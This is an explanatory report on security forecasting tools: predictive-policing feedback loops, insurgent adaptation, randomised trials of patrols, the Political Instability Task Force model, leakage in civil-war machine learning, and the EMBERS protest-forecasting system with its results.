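A forecast can also seem to confirm itself, because police record more crime where they patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled an officer who visits one of two areas each day and can record crime only there. The more crimes recorded in an area, the more likely the officer is to go there next. Suppose a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in the first area and 11% in the second. Patrols in proportion to crime would split about 48 to 52, but in the model the officer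 eventually goes only to the second area.

The strength of this loop depends on who discovers the crime. Officers find many drug offences themselves, whereas a burgled household will usually call the police wherever the patrols are. Ensign and colleagues found that residents' reports weaken the loop without removing it. They correct for it by having the software discard a share of the incidents patrols find in an area, in proportion to how often patrols go there. If officers spend 90% of their days in an area, the software ignores 90% of the incidents they discover there. In simulations, this brought the predictions back to the true crime rates, on the generous assumption that patrols discover crime at its true rate wherever they go.

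### Adversaries who move away from the pattern

Unlike drivers, who aren't trying to defeat a traffic forecast, insurgents have good reason to defeat a forecast of their attacks. If 80% of attacks on a town come up a valley and 20% over a ridge, a tool that monitors only the valley would find 80% of the attacks in the old records. Once the army acts on the tool's warnings, the insurgents could notice soldiers waiting in the valley, even without knowing that the software exists, and shift until 80% of their attacks come over the ridge. The tool's recall would then drop to 20%.

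Ordinary drift would happen even if nobody used the tool. For example, a new road or a drought can change the pattern of attacks, and old data can show roughly how fast such changes happen. Adaptation happens when insurgents change their behaviour because someone acts on the warnings. It tends to weaken the most reliable signs most, since those bring the most patrols. Old data can't show how fast insurgents will adapt, because in those years they had no reason to avoid the pattern. Retraining on the new attacks helps only until they change their behaviour again. They can also feed the system false signs, for example by sending a few men up the valley as a decoy.

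Spahr does not report that the Taliban adapted to Raven Sentry, which ran for less than a year. But he expects adversaries to learn to trick such systems, and recalls that Iraqi insurgents burned tyres in the streets to blind the cameras on American aircraft. There is better evidence from a related contest, over roadside bombs in Afghanistan. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) found that the bombs did not become less effective while the US invested heavily in countering them. Qualitative evidence suggested that new designs and tactics were the reason.

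The defender can still benefit when attackers adapt. The ridge may be slower to cross, or impassable with heavy weapons. A tool that forces attackers onto a worse route has helped the defender, even though its score will only fall.

### Scoring warnings that people act on

The simplest remedy is to record what anyone did about each warning. The Markup could test Geolitica's accuracy only in Plainfield, because only Plainfield's police department, out of 38, supplied enough patrol records. But records alone can mislead, because people don't choose at random which warnings to act on. Suppose a commander has warnings for 100 towns and sends patrols to the 50 at highest risk, where they cut the chance of attack from 80% to 40%. The chance in the other 50 towns was already 40%. The records will show 20 attacks in each group, which makes the patrols look ineffective even though they prevented 20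 attacks.

Comparing each patrolled town with a similar unpatrolled town deals with part of this problem. The towns have to match on everything that matters, including things that only the commander noticed. Patrols in one town also must not affect attacks in the other, but attackers can travel. If two towns would each have had ten attacks, and patrols in one push three of its attacks to the other, the patrolled town has seven and the unpatrolled town has thirteen. The patrols then appear to have cut attacks by almost half, even though the total is still 20.

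Withholding some warnings at random avoids the commander's selection, because chance alone decides who gets a response. (Attackers can still move from one town to another.) Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, work out how many cases such a test needs. In the simplest setting, the minimum for each group is

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

where s is the sum of the two groups' event rates and d is the difference between them. If patrols cut attacks after a warning from 70% to 35%, N is about 16. If they cut crimes in a predicted box from 0.6% to 0.3%, N is about 3,800. At these sizes the expected difference only just reaches the usual threshold for significance, so a real effect would go undetected about half the time. Doubling the numbers raises the chance of detecting it to roughly 80%. At the rate Geolitica issued predictions of robbery and assault in Plainfield,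 even the smaller test would have taken 13 months.

In Afghanistan, withholding even a small number of warnings would have done serious harm. If the headquarters had kept back warnings for 16 towns, about 11 of the towns would have been attacked, and patrols could have prevented five or six of those attacks. A commander would have had to tell the Afghan government that the Americans had a warning and chose at random whether to pass it on. Few commanders would agree to that, and one who already trusts the tool would see no point in the deaths.

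Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested the kind of model behind PredPol in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day a crime analyst and the software separately drew up maps of boxes to patrol, and a random draw decided which map the officers received. The officers did not know that there were two kinds of map. Mohler and colleagues considered it neither practical nor ethical to withdraw police from an area, and this design let them randomise without doing so.

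In the Southwest division, the software's boxes contained 4.7% of the target crimes (46 of 986) on days when officers had the analyst's map. The analyst's boxes contained 2.1% on days when officers did not have them, and random boxes would have contained about 1%. The software's share fell to 3.9% (38 of 981) on days when officers patrolled its boxes. Patrols that deter crime would produce a fall, but a difference of eight crimes could easily be chance. Mohler and colleagues separately analysed patrol time in all three divisions and estimated that patrols using the software's maps reduced crime by 7.4% on average. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* points out that several of these researchers had a financial stake in PredPol, and that RAND's randomised trial of another forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

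A commander short of aircraft could borrow the Los Angeles design. If two towns have equally serious warnings and there is only one drone, tossing a coin leaves the towns no worse off than choosing on a hunch, and after enough tosses the headquarters would know whether the drone made a difference. The commander could also randomise the type of response. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to a briefing about the predicted areas, a marked car, an unmarked car or a control group. An army could drop the control group and give every threatened town some help, but it would then learn only which response worked better, not how often the warnings would have come true without a response.

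## Forecasting civil war and state failure: the Political Instability Task Force model

About three civil wars or collapses of government begin worldwide in an average year. Forecasters therefore have to learn from decades of history, and may wait years to find out whether a model still works. Forecasting tools for attacks and burglaries can build up a record within months because those events are much more common.

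The best-known model of this kind came from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA. The Council on Foreign Relations says the US government began the project in 1994 to anticipate serious instability two years ahead. The task force's forecasting models came into active use around 2005, according to Parus Analytics, a political forecasting company.

### Four variables and a two-year lead

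In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues counted three kinds of event as instability: civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths, sudden collapses of state authority or of democracy, and mass killings of an ethnic or political group. They found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, which began in only 1.9% of about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year). They had usable data from two years before the onset for 117 of these episodes.

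The Task Force had so few cases that it borrowed the case-control method from medicine, which compares patients who have a rare disease with similar people who do not. For each onset of instability, it randomly selected three stable countries from the same region and year. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for example, the Task Force compared it with three African countries that were stable from 1965 to 1971, using data from 1967 for all four. Matching by region kept the model from predicting instability merely because a country was in Africa, which had more crises than Europe.

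They tested many variables and kept four.

| Variable | Comparison | Ratio of the odds of instability two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Type of government | Partial democracy with factional politics, against full autocracy | 37 |
| Infant mortality, relative to the world average | Country at the 75th percentile, against the 25th | 6.6 |
| Neighbours in conflict | Four or more, against fewer | 22 |
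| State discrimination against a minority | Present, against absent | 1.9 |

"Factional" means that polarised blocs compete for total control, as in Thailand before the 2006 coup. The model is a logistic regression, an old and simple method in which each risk factor multiplies the odds of a crisis. A factional partial democracy that also discriminates against a minority has 37 × 1.9, or about 70, times the odds of a full autocracy that does not, if the two are otherwise alike. These ratios are uncertain because the data include few crises. The 95% confidence interval for the factor of 37 is 13.5 to 101.

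The model ranks countries by risk, and the user chooses a cut-off. Goldstone and colleagues chose one at which the model missed onsets and misclassified stable cases at about the same rate. It correctly classified 80.3% of the onsets and 81.8% of the stable cases, which is why it is known for 80% accuracy. A leading rival model, built on the variables of James Fearon and David Laitin, was about 71% accurate. Neural networks did not do substantially better than the Goldstone model, which uses only four variables.

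### From 80% accuracy to 7% precision

The researchers drew three stable cases for each onset, so onsets made up a quarter of the matched sample. At the rates above, the model flagged 94 of the 117 onsets and 64 of the 351 stable cases, so 59% of the cases it flagged were onsets. Worldwide, fewer than one country-year in 50 is an onset.

Goldstone and colleagues also tested the model under these more realistic conditions. They imagined an analyst who, each year from 1995 to 2004, ranked every eligible country using data from two years earlier and flagged the riskiest fifth.

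| | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 |

In the realistic test, recall was 86% and the false-positive rate 19%, about as good as in the matched samples. But only 18 of the 251 flags were correct, a precision of 7%, or about 13 wrong flags for each right one. The difference between the tests was even larger in the riskiest tenth of cases, where 87% were onsets in the matched samples, compared with 11% (14 of about 125 country-years) in the realistic test.

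The model separated risky countries from safe ones equally well in both tests. Precision fell because onsets were much rarer in the second test, and rarity also lowered precision in SKYNET's search for couriers. Forecasting stability for every country would have been 98% accurate overall, compared with 81% for the model, but would have missed every crisis.

The matched sample could also have made the model look more accurate than it was. A stable case had to stay stable for at least two years before and four years after the year observed. This excluded countries just emerging from a crisis or about to enter one, which are probably the hardest to classify. The exclusion probably made little difference, because the error rates barely changed in the realistic test, which left out only countries with ongoing crises and very new states.

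### When a ranked list is enough

Defenders of the model can argue that a list of 25 countries a year is still useful, even though only about two of them collapse. The Council on Foreign Relations paper treats early warning as a measure of relative risk, and the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) says such models supplement analysts' traditional work.

Also, many of the countries counted as false alarms do have an onset later. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth have an onset within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. The realistic test supports this estimate, since a country that faces an 11% risk every year has about a 44% chance of an onset within five years and a 69% chance within ten.

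Whether a flag is worth acting on depends on costs. It is if

p × s > c

where p is the chance of a crisis, s is what the action saves if the crisis comes, and c is what the action costs. Take an embassy evacuation plan that costs $1 million to prepare and saves $50 million in a crisis (both figures are invented). For a stable country picked at random, p is 1.7% and the expected saving is $0.85 million, so the plan isn't worth preparing. For a flagged country, p is 7% and the expected saving is about $3.6 million, so it is. Withdrawing the staff now might cost $20 million and save $100 million in a crisis. The expected saving is then about $7 million, and the staff should stay.

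The list therefore suits cheap, reversible preparations, such as assigning more analysts, training linguists or checking stocks of relief supplies. It does not justify evacuations, sanctions or sending troops. Those also depend on timing, and the model can identify a fragile country but not the year in which instability will begin. Its variables change slowly, and its accuracy fell only to 75% when Goldstone and colleagues used data from four years before the onset instead of two.

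An intelligence service could also use the list to decide which countries to stop watching. This is riskier because it depends on the model's recall staying high in years on which nobody has tested it.

### How the pattern changed

*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) reassessed the model's performance in different periods. It found that the model's predictive power varied substantially, peaking in 1995–2004, the decade covered by the realistic test, and was relatively poor in more recent years.

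Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings of 2011 did not alone account for the decline, although the uprisings took place in autocracies and the model gives full autocracies the lowest risk of any type of government. They also found similar problems in two other forecasting efforts, one for nonviolent uprisings and one for armed conflict. They conclude that the drivers of instability change over time.

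This is concept drift, and an invented example shows why it is hard to notice. A model is used to monitor 100 stable countries, 20 of which are partial democracies with factionalism.

| | Yearly risk in the 20 factional democracies | Yearly risk in the other 80 countries | Onsets a year | Recall if the model flags the 20 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old period | 8% | 0.5% | 1.6 + 0.4 = 2 | 80% | 8% |
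| New period | 4% | 1.5% | 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 | 40% | 4% |

Checks on the inputs and the base rate detect no change, because the numbers of factional democracies and onsets are the same in both periods. But recall has halved, because most crises now start in countries that the model classifies as low-risk.

The analyst can discover this only by counting how many onsets the model catches, and there are only about two a year. If the model catches only two of the first four, that may be bad luck, since a model with 80% recall would do that badly 18% of the time. Catching only four of the first ten would be strong evidence that recall has fallen, because such a model would do that badly less than 1% of the time. But ten onsets take about five years, and the government would have relied on the outdated list throughout.

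Frequent retraining helps only to a limited extent. In their realistic test, Goldstone and colleagues re-estimated the model every year, but each year added only about two onsets to roughly 100 old ones, so the earlier decades still dominated. Discarding those decades would leave too little data to estimate the model's seven coefficients, since only 17 onsets in the dataset date from 1995–2003.

Part of the later decline may also come from how the researchers chose the variables. The imaginary analyst of 1994 used only past data to set the weights, but the researchers had picked the four variables using onsets up to 2003, so they had already seen most of the crises in the test. This may have made the model look better up to 2003 than it would later. Only four of the 21 onsets were new to their data, and the model flagged three of them, missing Thailand in 2004. That is encouraging, but four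 cases are very few. The choice of variables doesn't explain why the model did better in 1995–2004 than in earlier decades, because crises from those decades had also influenced the choice. Changes in what drives instability are the more natural explanation.

### Leakage in civil war forecasting

Goldstone and colleagues let information from the test period influence their model, a mild form of leakage. Worse cases followed when political scientists began using machine learning.

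In 2016, David Muchlinski and colleagues claimed that random forests, the method SKYNET used, predicted the onset of civil war much better than logistic regression. Other researchers cited the result prominently. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg then examined the code behind it for *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It* (2018).

Wars are rare, so a model trained on historical data can do well by always forecasting peace. To prevent this, researchers often discard most of the peaceful years so that years of peace and war are balanced. This is a legitimate way to train a model, as long as the test cases stay unbalanced.

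The researchers then cross-validate the model. They divide the data into, for example, ten parts, train the model on nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat this until they have tested it on every part. If they balanced the data before dividing them, half the cases in every test part are wars. A model with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate then has a precision of 80%. If only 1.7% of country-years are onsets, the same model's precision is under 7%.

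Researchers also use cross-validation to choose a model's settings, by trying several versions and keeping the best. The score they report should then come from cases that played no part in training or in that choice. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg found that Muchlinski and colleagues had instead reported how well the best model did on its own training data. Such a score particularly overstates how well a random forest will predict new cases. The forest's trees keep splitting the training cases until they have separated nearly all the wars from the peaceful years, even where the differences are accidental. When the forest then predicts one of those cases, most of its trees have already been trained on that case and its outcome.

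To measure the effect of the error, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg trained the model on 1945–1989 and tested it on 1990–2000. They used a score that averages precision across all thresholds, where guessing scores roughly the base rate. The model scored 0.43 under the faulty procedure and 0.07 under the proper test. They also ran the procedures on simulated data with 90 input variables unrelated to the outcome. No model can do better than guessing on such data, but both balancing too early and reporting training scores made the model appear to do so.

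Muchlinski and colleagues had reported a separate test on new data, in which the random forest found nine of 20 civil war onsets. The file for that test lacked some of the variables the model needed. According to Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, the code had picked 737 probabilities at random from the model's earlier predictions and attached them to the new cases, so the nine hits were due to chance. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg could discover this only by reading the code alongside the article.

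*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) examines whether this was an isolated case. It defines leakage broadly, to cover three kinds of error: the training and test data are not properly separated, the model uses an input it could not legitimately have, or the test cases do not represent the cases the claim is about. Reviews in 17 scientific fields had found leakage in 294 papers in total.

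A review of civil war forecasting found 12 papers that tested their forecasts on separate data and shared complete code. Four had errors, and those four were the only ones that claimed complex machine learning was better than logistic regression. All four were published in leading journals.

- Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in missing values in the training and test data together.
- Two others had wrongly reused a dataset with missing values already filled in. One was by Yu Wang, whose paper was itself a comment on Muchlinski's.
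- The fourth had used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome.

Filling in missing values can make a model look better at forecasting than it is. If a country's growth figure is missing, the software estimates it from similar cases, and it may use whether the country had a civil war to select those cases. The estimate then resembles the growth figure of a country at war, and the model appears to predict the war from economic data.

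After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, three of the four complex models did no better than logistic regression. In Wang's paper, the complex model's advantage in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The logistic regressions had been designed to explain past wars, not to forecast new ones. The finding covers one body of data, mostly slow-moving national statistics, so complex models could still gain more from richer sources. But it agrees with what Goldstone and colleagues found with neural networks in 2010.

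Small test sets are a problem even when the code is correct. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models. One of them, by Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis, reported an AUC of 0.85 on a test set with 11 onsets. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 and found that the model was not significantly better than any of the four it was reported to outperform.

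Even properly done cross-validation would not have revealed concept drift, because it usually splits the years at random. A model tested on 1990 may have trained on 1995, and every period is represented in training. Keevers argues against treating cross-validation as a substitute for other kinds of testing in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, a report from Australia's defence science agency.

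### Onset and continuation

The task force left countries with ongoing crises out of its forecasts. Many other models include them, which makes their scores look much better. Suppose 15 of 100 countries are at war, and each year two wars end and two begin elsewhere. A rule that predicts no change would be right about 96 countries and would predict 13 of next year's 15 wars, but neither of the two new ones.

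The same thing happens within countries. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Bazzi et al., 2022) studied Colombia and Indonesia because both have unusually detailed local records, close to the best available anywhere. It combined two decades of data on violent events with hundreds of risk factors to forecast violence a year ahead. The models reliably identified persistent hot spots, most of which a police or army commander would already know, but were poor at predicting new outbreaks or escalations. Given the quality of the data, the researchers regarded this as a best case that still fell short of a workable warning system.

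Civil war is even harder to forecast in a country long at peace, because there is no recent violence to base a forecast on. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2018), Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh used software to sort the words in newspaper reports into topics, then tracked how the mix of topics changed within each country. This matters because a model that compares countries tends to flag the ones that have had wars before. They found the news topics particularly useful where risk was rising in a previously peaceful country.

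Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025), in *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, took the use of news further. Their data come from more than 120 million articles on about 60 countries and consist of monthly counts of 20 kinds of event, including arrests, censorship and declarations of martial law. They tried to forecast, three and six months ahead, the onset of armed conflict, defined as at least 25 battle deaths.

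| Test | Onsets in the test | AUC, 3 months ahead | AUC, 6 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Successive periods over about ten years | 67 (3 months), 64 (6 months) | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The perfect score rests on a single onset, in Mali in September 2023, which the model had ranked above everything else. Mali had already been through a decade of war, so new fighting there was not especially surprising. In the longer test, Soltani and colleagues repeatedly trained the model on the past and tested it on the months that followed, much as Goldstone and colleagues had done year by year. Precision averaged across thresholds was 0.03 at three months and 0.02 at six, compared with about 0.01 for guessing. Even at a precision of 3%, an official would receive about 32 false alarms for each real onset. Soltani and colleagues credit their monthly news data with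 improving the forecasts, but they report no conflict results for the model without those data, so the size of any improvement is unclear.

The same approach did far better at forecasting when the US State Department would issue a new high-level travel warning. AUC was 0.87 at both three and six months, and average precision was 0.26 and 0.31 respectively, against about 0.01 for guessing. This may be partly because a travel warning is one department's decision and follows events already reported in the news, such as martial law. The pandemic also caused a spike in warnings in 2020, and the model includes a marker for countries with a pandemic-related warning. The marker must describe only months before the one being forecast, as the researchers say their framework requires, because otherwise it would reveal the warning the model is meant to forecast.

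## Forecasting protests: the EMBERS system

Protests are far more common than civil wars. Newspapers in ten Latin American countries report hundreds every month, so developers can test a forecasting system on new events within weeks. A team led from Virginia Tech built EMBERS with funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and the system went through an unusually strict test of this kind. From November 2012 it emailed IARPA its warnings as it produced them, about 40 a day, and MITRE, a non-profit research company, scored them. This meant the developers could not adjust a forecast after seeing the result.

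### From tweets to a warning

*'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that took in tweets, news, blogs, Facebook event pages, exchange rates and figures on the use of Tor, a network that hides people's identity and location online. Software first worked out the place and date each message referred to, turning "tomorrow" in a note about a union meeting into 15 January 2013. Five models then made separate forecasts.

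- The planned-protest model looked for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. It ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets.
- The volume model counted protest-related words in tweets and news, added the economic and Tor data, and estimated the probability of unrest in each country.
- The query-expansion model started from a few words such as "march", found tweets that contained them, and added other words typical of those tweets until the list settled. In Venezuela in 2014 it picked up protests over a shortage of toilet paper, which nobody would have put on a fixed list.
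- The cascade model measured how a topic spread from Twitter users to their followers.
- The history model ignored all these signals. It assumed that any combination of city, group, reason and weekday that had occurred at least twice in the past three months would occur again.

A final program merged duplicate warnings, filled in missing details with the most common past values, and dropped warnings with low predicted scores. Each finished warning gave a date, a city, a group, a reason, whether there would be violence, and a probability. One warning was for a violent protest by business people in Caracas over economic policy on 18 February 2014.

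### How the scoring worked

MITRE's analysts read newspapers and listed the protests they reported. A warning could match a listed protest if it named the same country, gave a date within seven days of the real one, and went out before the newspaper report. Each match received a quality score out of 4:

quality = date + place + type + group

Each part is worth up to 1. The date score falls by a seventh for every day of error. The place score is made up of a third each for the right country, state and city. The type score is made up of a third each for forecasting unrest at all, identifying the reason for it and correctly forecasting whether it is violent. The group score is 1 if the forecast names the right group and 0 otherwise.

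Suppose EMBERS forecasts that teachers in Recife, in north-eastern Brazil, will protest peacefully over pay. No protest happens there on the forecast day, but teachers riot over pay in Porto Alegre, about 3,000 km to the south.

| Part | Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 10 June | 10 June | 1 |
| Place | Recife | Porto Alegre | 0.33 |
| Type | Pay, peaceful | Pay, violent | 0.67 |
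| Group | Teachers | Teachers | 1 |
| Total | | | 3 |

IARPA's target for average quality after the first year was 3. The scoring matches this warning for Recife to a protest in Porto Alegre and counts it as a success in both precision and recall, even though the police in Recife would consider it a false alarm and those in Porto Alegre would say they had no warning. A stricter optional rule, requiring the two places to be within 300 km of each other, would have rejected the match.

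The scorers paired warnings with protests one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the best quality. In a country with protests on most days, nearly every warning could be paired with some protest, and the results for one month suggest that this happened. Recall was 100% and precision 45% in Brazil, while recall was 65% and precision 100% in Paraguay. In seven of the ten countries, either precision or recall was exactly 100%, as would be expected if almost any warning could match almost any protest and pairing stopped only when one or the other ran out. Precision and recall may therefore mostly reflect how close the number of warnings was to the number of protests.

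Lead time was the time between the warning and the newspaper report, so a warning sent on the evening of a march would count as a day early if the paper covered the march the next morning.

### Results against the targets and against history

Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, give the results for the first three years.

| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
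|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 3.9 days | 7.5 days | 9.8 days | 7 days |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Recall | 80% | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Precision | 59% | 94% | 87% | 80% |
| Probability score | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

By the third year EMBERS had beaten three of the targets and narrowly missed the other two. The probability score for each warning is 1 minus the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a match, 0 for none). A system that gave every warning the same probability, equal to its overall precision, would have scored about 0.76, 0.94 and 0.89, better than EMBERS each time. But Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that warnings with higher probabilities matched more often, so the probabilities were somewhat informative.

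The main baseline simply issued warnings at the rate at which protests had occurred over the past three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 quality points higher, or 1.0 higher under the 300 km rule, and made almost twice as many perfect forecasts in 2013. The live data therefore helped, especially in finding the right city.

Much of the quality still came from protests that repeat. In Argentina, for example, mothers of people who disappeared under the dictatorship protest in the same square on the same day every week, which a police chief can expect without software. In the one month for which Ramakrishnan and colleagues compare the five models, the history model averaged 3.0 for quality, at least as high as any of the models that read tweets and news, and the whole system averaged 3.11. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026), which forecasts roadblocks in Bolivia, first models the regular pattern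 and then measures what news text adds to it.

### Brazil in June 2013 and other surges

In June 2013, a rise in bus fares from 3 reais to 3.20 set off the largest protests in Brazil's recent history. The 2014 paper presents EMBERS as having successfully forecast the "uptick and downtick" of these protests. In 2016, Muthiah and colleagues, many of them from the same team, listed the start of the protests among the system's misses, although EMBERS had forecast their later growth and peak.

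About 68% of EMBERS's warnings in this period came from its planned-protest model, so most of them relied on public announcements of protests. They were still useful. On 26 June the system warned of a protest in Fortaleza, and the next day about 5,000 people clashed with police near the football stadium there. But by then people across the country already knew that protests were spreading and that many were in cities hosting an international tournament.

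The team also tested EMBERS on surprising events in general. They used the previous three months to calculate how many protests to expect for each combination of country, group and reason, and called a combination surprising if the real number was more than five standard deviations from the expected one. EMBERS found more of these protests than the simple rule did. In quiet months, such as November 2013, the two performed about equally well.

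This is good evidence that EMBERS could follow a surge already under way, but weaker evidence that it could predict one. The test groups protests by month, and a surprising month includes all the weeks after the first outbreak, so a system could do well on it while missing the first days of every surge. Four of the 13 examples in the 2016 paper are the second month of a surge already on the list.

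Mexico in October 2014 is a better example of early warning. Police had opened fire on students in late September, and 43 students went missing. EMBERS forecast the rise in protests about three days ahead. In Venezuela that February, it picked up early calls to protest in the city of San Cristóbal and correctly forecast that students would take part and that there would be violence. In both cases the incident that provoked the protests had already happened. Muthiah and colleagues say the hard part is telling which incidents will set off mass protests. Models in which people have different thresholds for joining a crowd help to explain why.

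Two other misses had more ordinary causes. In early 2015 the engineers replaced the program that read dates. The new one did not support Portuguese, so they translated its Spanish rules, but these were not enough. As a result, the planned-protest model missed many announcements, and EMBERS failed to forecast the sudden growth of Brazil's protests that March, when about a million people took part. In Mexico, protesters advertised a march on 1 December 2014 with the hashtag #1Dmx, which the software did not recognise as a date. EMBERS predicted a nationwide event for that day but not its size or the cities involved.

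### What the record of protests leaves out

MITRE's analysts could list a protest only if a newspaper had reported it, so the scores measure how well EMBERS forecast newspaper reports. Suppose a country has 100 protests a month, its papers report 80, and EMBERS issues 80 warnings, each matching a reported protest. The government then closes half the papers, and the rest report only 40 protests. If EMBERS still issues 80 warnings, at most 40 can match a report, so its precision falls to 50% or lower even though the number of protests hasn't changed. If the developers retrain the system on the new reports, it will forecast fewer protests.

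Many forecasting systems rely on databases that software compiles. EMBERS used two of the best known, GDELT and ICEWS, which extract events automatically from news articles. *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016) found major problems with the reliability and validity of both. Naren Ramakrishnan of the EMBERS team, one of the paper's four authors, had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults. Singer's *Study*, a summary from Northeastern University, gives some of the numbers. Only 21% of GDELT's protest events referred to real protests, partly because software can mistake a candidate "protesting" a rival's comments for a demonstration. ICEWS did better but listed some protests more than once. It agreed with SPEED, a database that combines human and automated coding, on 10.3% of protests.

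ACLED, a non-profit organisation that records political violence and protest, has researchers code each event. This avoids many duplicates but still misses protests that nobody reported. For India in 2016, GDELT listed 59,422 protest events, ACLED about 9,600 and ICEWS about 8,500. ACLED and ICEWS have similar totals but may list different protests.

A constant rate of duplication would do little harm, because a model could learn to allow for it, but a changing rate is a problem. If foreign reporters arrive and each protest produces 30 articles instead of three, a database that fails to merge them will show ten times as many protests, even if the actual number has not changed.

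Social media data are even less stable. Only about 5% of the tweets EMBERS could collect had a location tag, and these came disproportionately from wealthier people. When Muthiah and colleagues ran the system without social media, recall fell by 33%, but lead time rose by 30% because organisers often announced protests in traditional media first. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023, so anyone rebuilding EMBERS would have to pay for the data or accept lower recall.

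Users also move to other platforms. After Nepal's uprising in 2025, people chose an interim prime minister through a poll on the chat platform Discord, according to IGCC's *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*. Governments can cut off the data too, as Bangladesh did in July 2024 when it suspended some mobile internet services. A model that counts protest-related words might then indicate calm when the danger is greatest.

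### Forecasting armed and unarmed uprisings together

Most protests never threaten a government. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari (2022) tried to forecast the ones that do, along with armed conflicts, a year ahead. They called these protests unarmed uprisings and defined them as mainly nonviolent campaigns of at least 1,000 people that last a week or more and demand fundamental political change. They trained eight kinds of model, and five combinations of them, on data from 1995–2008 and tested them on data from 2009–2012.

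The best AUC was 0.978 for armed conflict and 0.829 for unarmed uprisings, compared with about 0.75 in the best earlier attempt to forecast unarmed uprisings. The score for armed conflict is probably higher partly because armed conflicts often last for years and the test counted every year, including those in which a conflict was already under way. The researchers left the previous year's conflict out of these models, but they acknowledge that their counts of political events may still indicate an ongoing conflict.

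For the Arab uprisings of 2011, the model that did best on unarmed uprisings gave these probabilities. All seven countries had one that year.

| Country | Forecast probability of an unarmed uprising in 2011 |
|---|---|
| Morocco | 97.5% |
| Egypt | 50.7% |
| Tunisia | 0.3% |
| Bahrain | 0.2% |
| Jordan | 0.1% |
| Iran | 0.1% |
| Syria | 0% |

The figure for Egypt is impressive, since few experts expected a revolution there. But a probability of 0.3% means about one uprising in 330 years, and Tunisia's uprising set off the others. The forecasts look better as a ranking. Seven countries in the region had no conflict of either kind, and all scored 0.04% or less, below every country in the table except Syria. However, no government would prepare for an uprising because its probability was 0.3% instead of 0.04%.

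The model also gave Egypt a high probability for 2012. This counted as a false alarm because the dataset has one campaign ending in 2011 and the next beginning in 2013, but large protests continued in 2012, including some against the military council that governed until the end of June.

Protest can also be the first stage of a civil war. *Reconceptualizing Conflict Emergence* (Frank, 2026) uses this idea in a model called the "Onset catcher", which forecasts deaths in civil conflict from the preceding risk of protest and low-level violence.

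### Forecasts before the uprisings of 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 Sheikh Hasina's party won its fourth consecutive election in Bangladesh. According to World Politics Review's *In Ousting Hasina, Bangladesh’s Student Movement Came Well-Prepared*, the party faced no credible threat to its power, and many analysts expected democracy to weaken further. That summer, student protests against a quota for government jobs grew into an uprising, and on 5 August Hasina fled to India. ACLED's *Asia-Pacific Overview* (2024) records more than 500 deaths in July and August. Dhar (2026), in *Who inherits the Gen Z uprisings?*, cites a later estimate of 1,400.

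Machine Learning for Peace (MLP), a project at the University of Pennsylvania, has the best claim to an early warning. In an update after the uprising, MLP said its previous report had "accurately predicted" the major protests that led to the government's collapse. That report used data only up to the end of May, so it may have been a real forecast of a break in the pattern. But MLP made this claim itself, after the event, and major protests are easier to forecast than the fall of a government.

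The project gives its accuracy as 70%. MLP explains that when it predicts a major event in a particular three-month period, one occurs about 70% of the time. This figure measures precision and covers many kinds of event besides protest. Like Raven Sentry's 70%, it needs a baseline for comparison. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Protest Tracker* counted significant antigovernment protests in more than 69 countries, over a third of the world's total, in the year to February 2026, but very few of these protests toppled a government.

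Other public systems gave less warning. The watch list in the July 2024 forecast from ACLED (2024) included Brazil, India and Cameroon but not Bangladesh. This was hardly a failure, because the system forecasts battles, explosions and violence against civilians, and uses protests and riots only as inputs, according to ACLED's *CAST methodology*. ACLED reported that the real worldwide total for July was 10% higher than the 12,348 events it had forecast, but a global total can be nearly right even when the forecast misses an uprising in one country.

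On 18 July, with at least 32 people dead, the security company Crisis24 forecast that unrest would probably last until at least late July (*Bangladesh*, 2024). It was right, but it was predicting that existing unrest would continue. The research organisation Crisis Group's monthly tracker listed Bangladesh among the places where conditions had worsened in July, but not among its four conflict risks for August, when Hasina fell from power.

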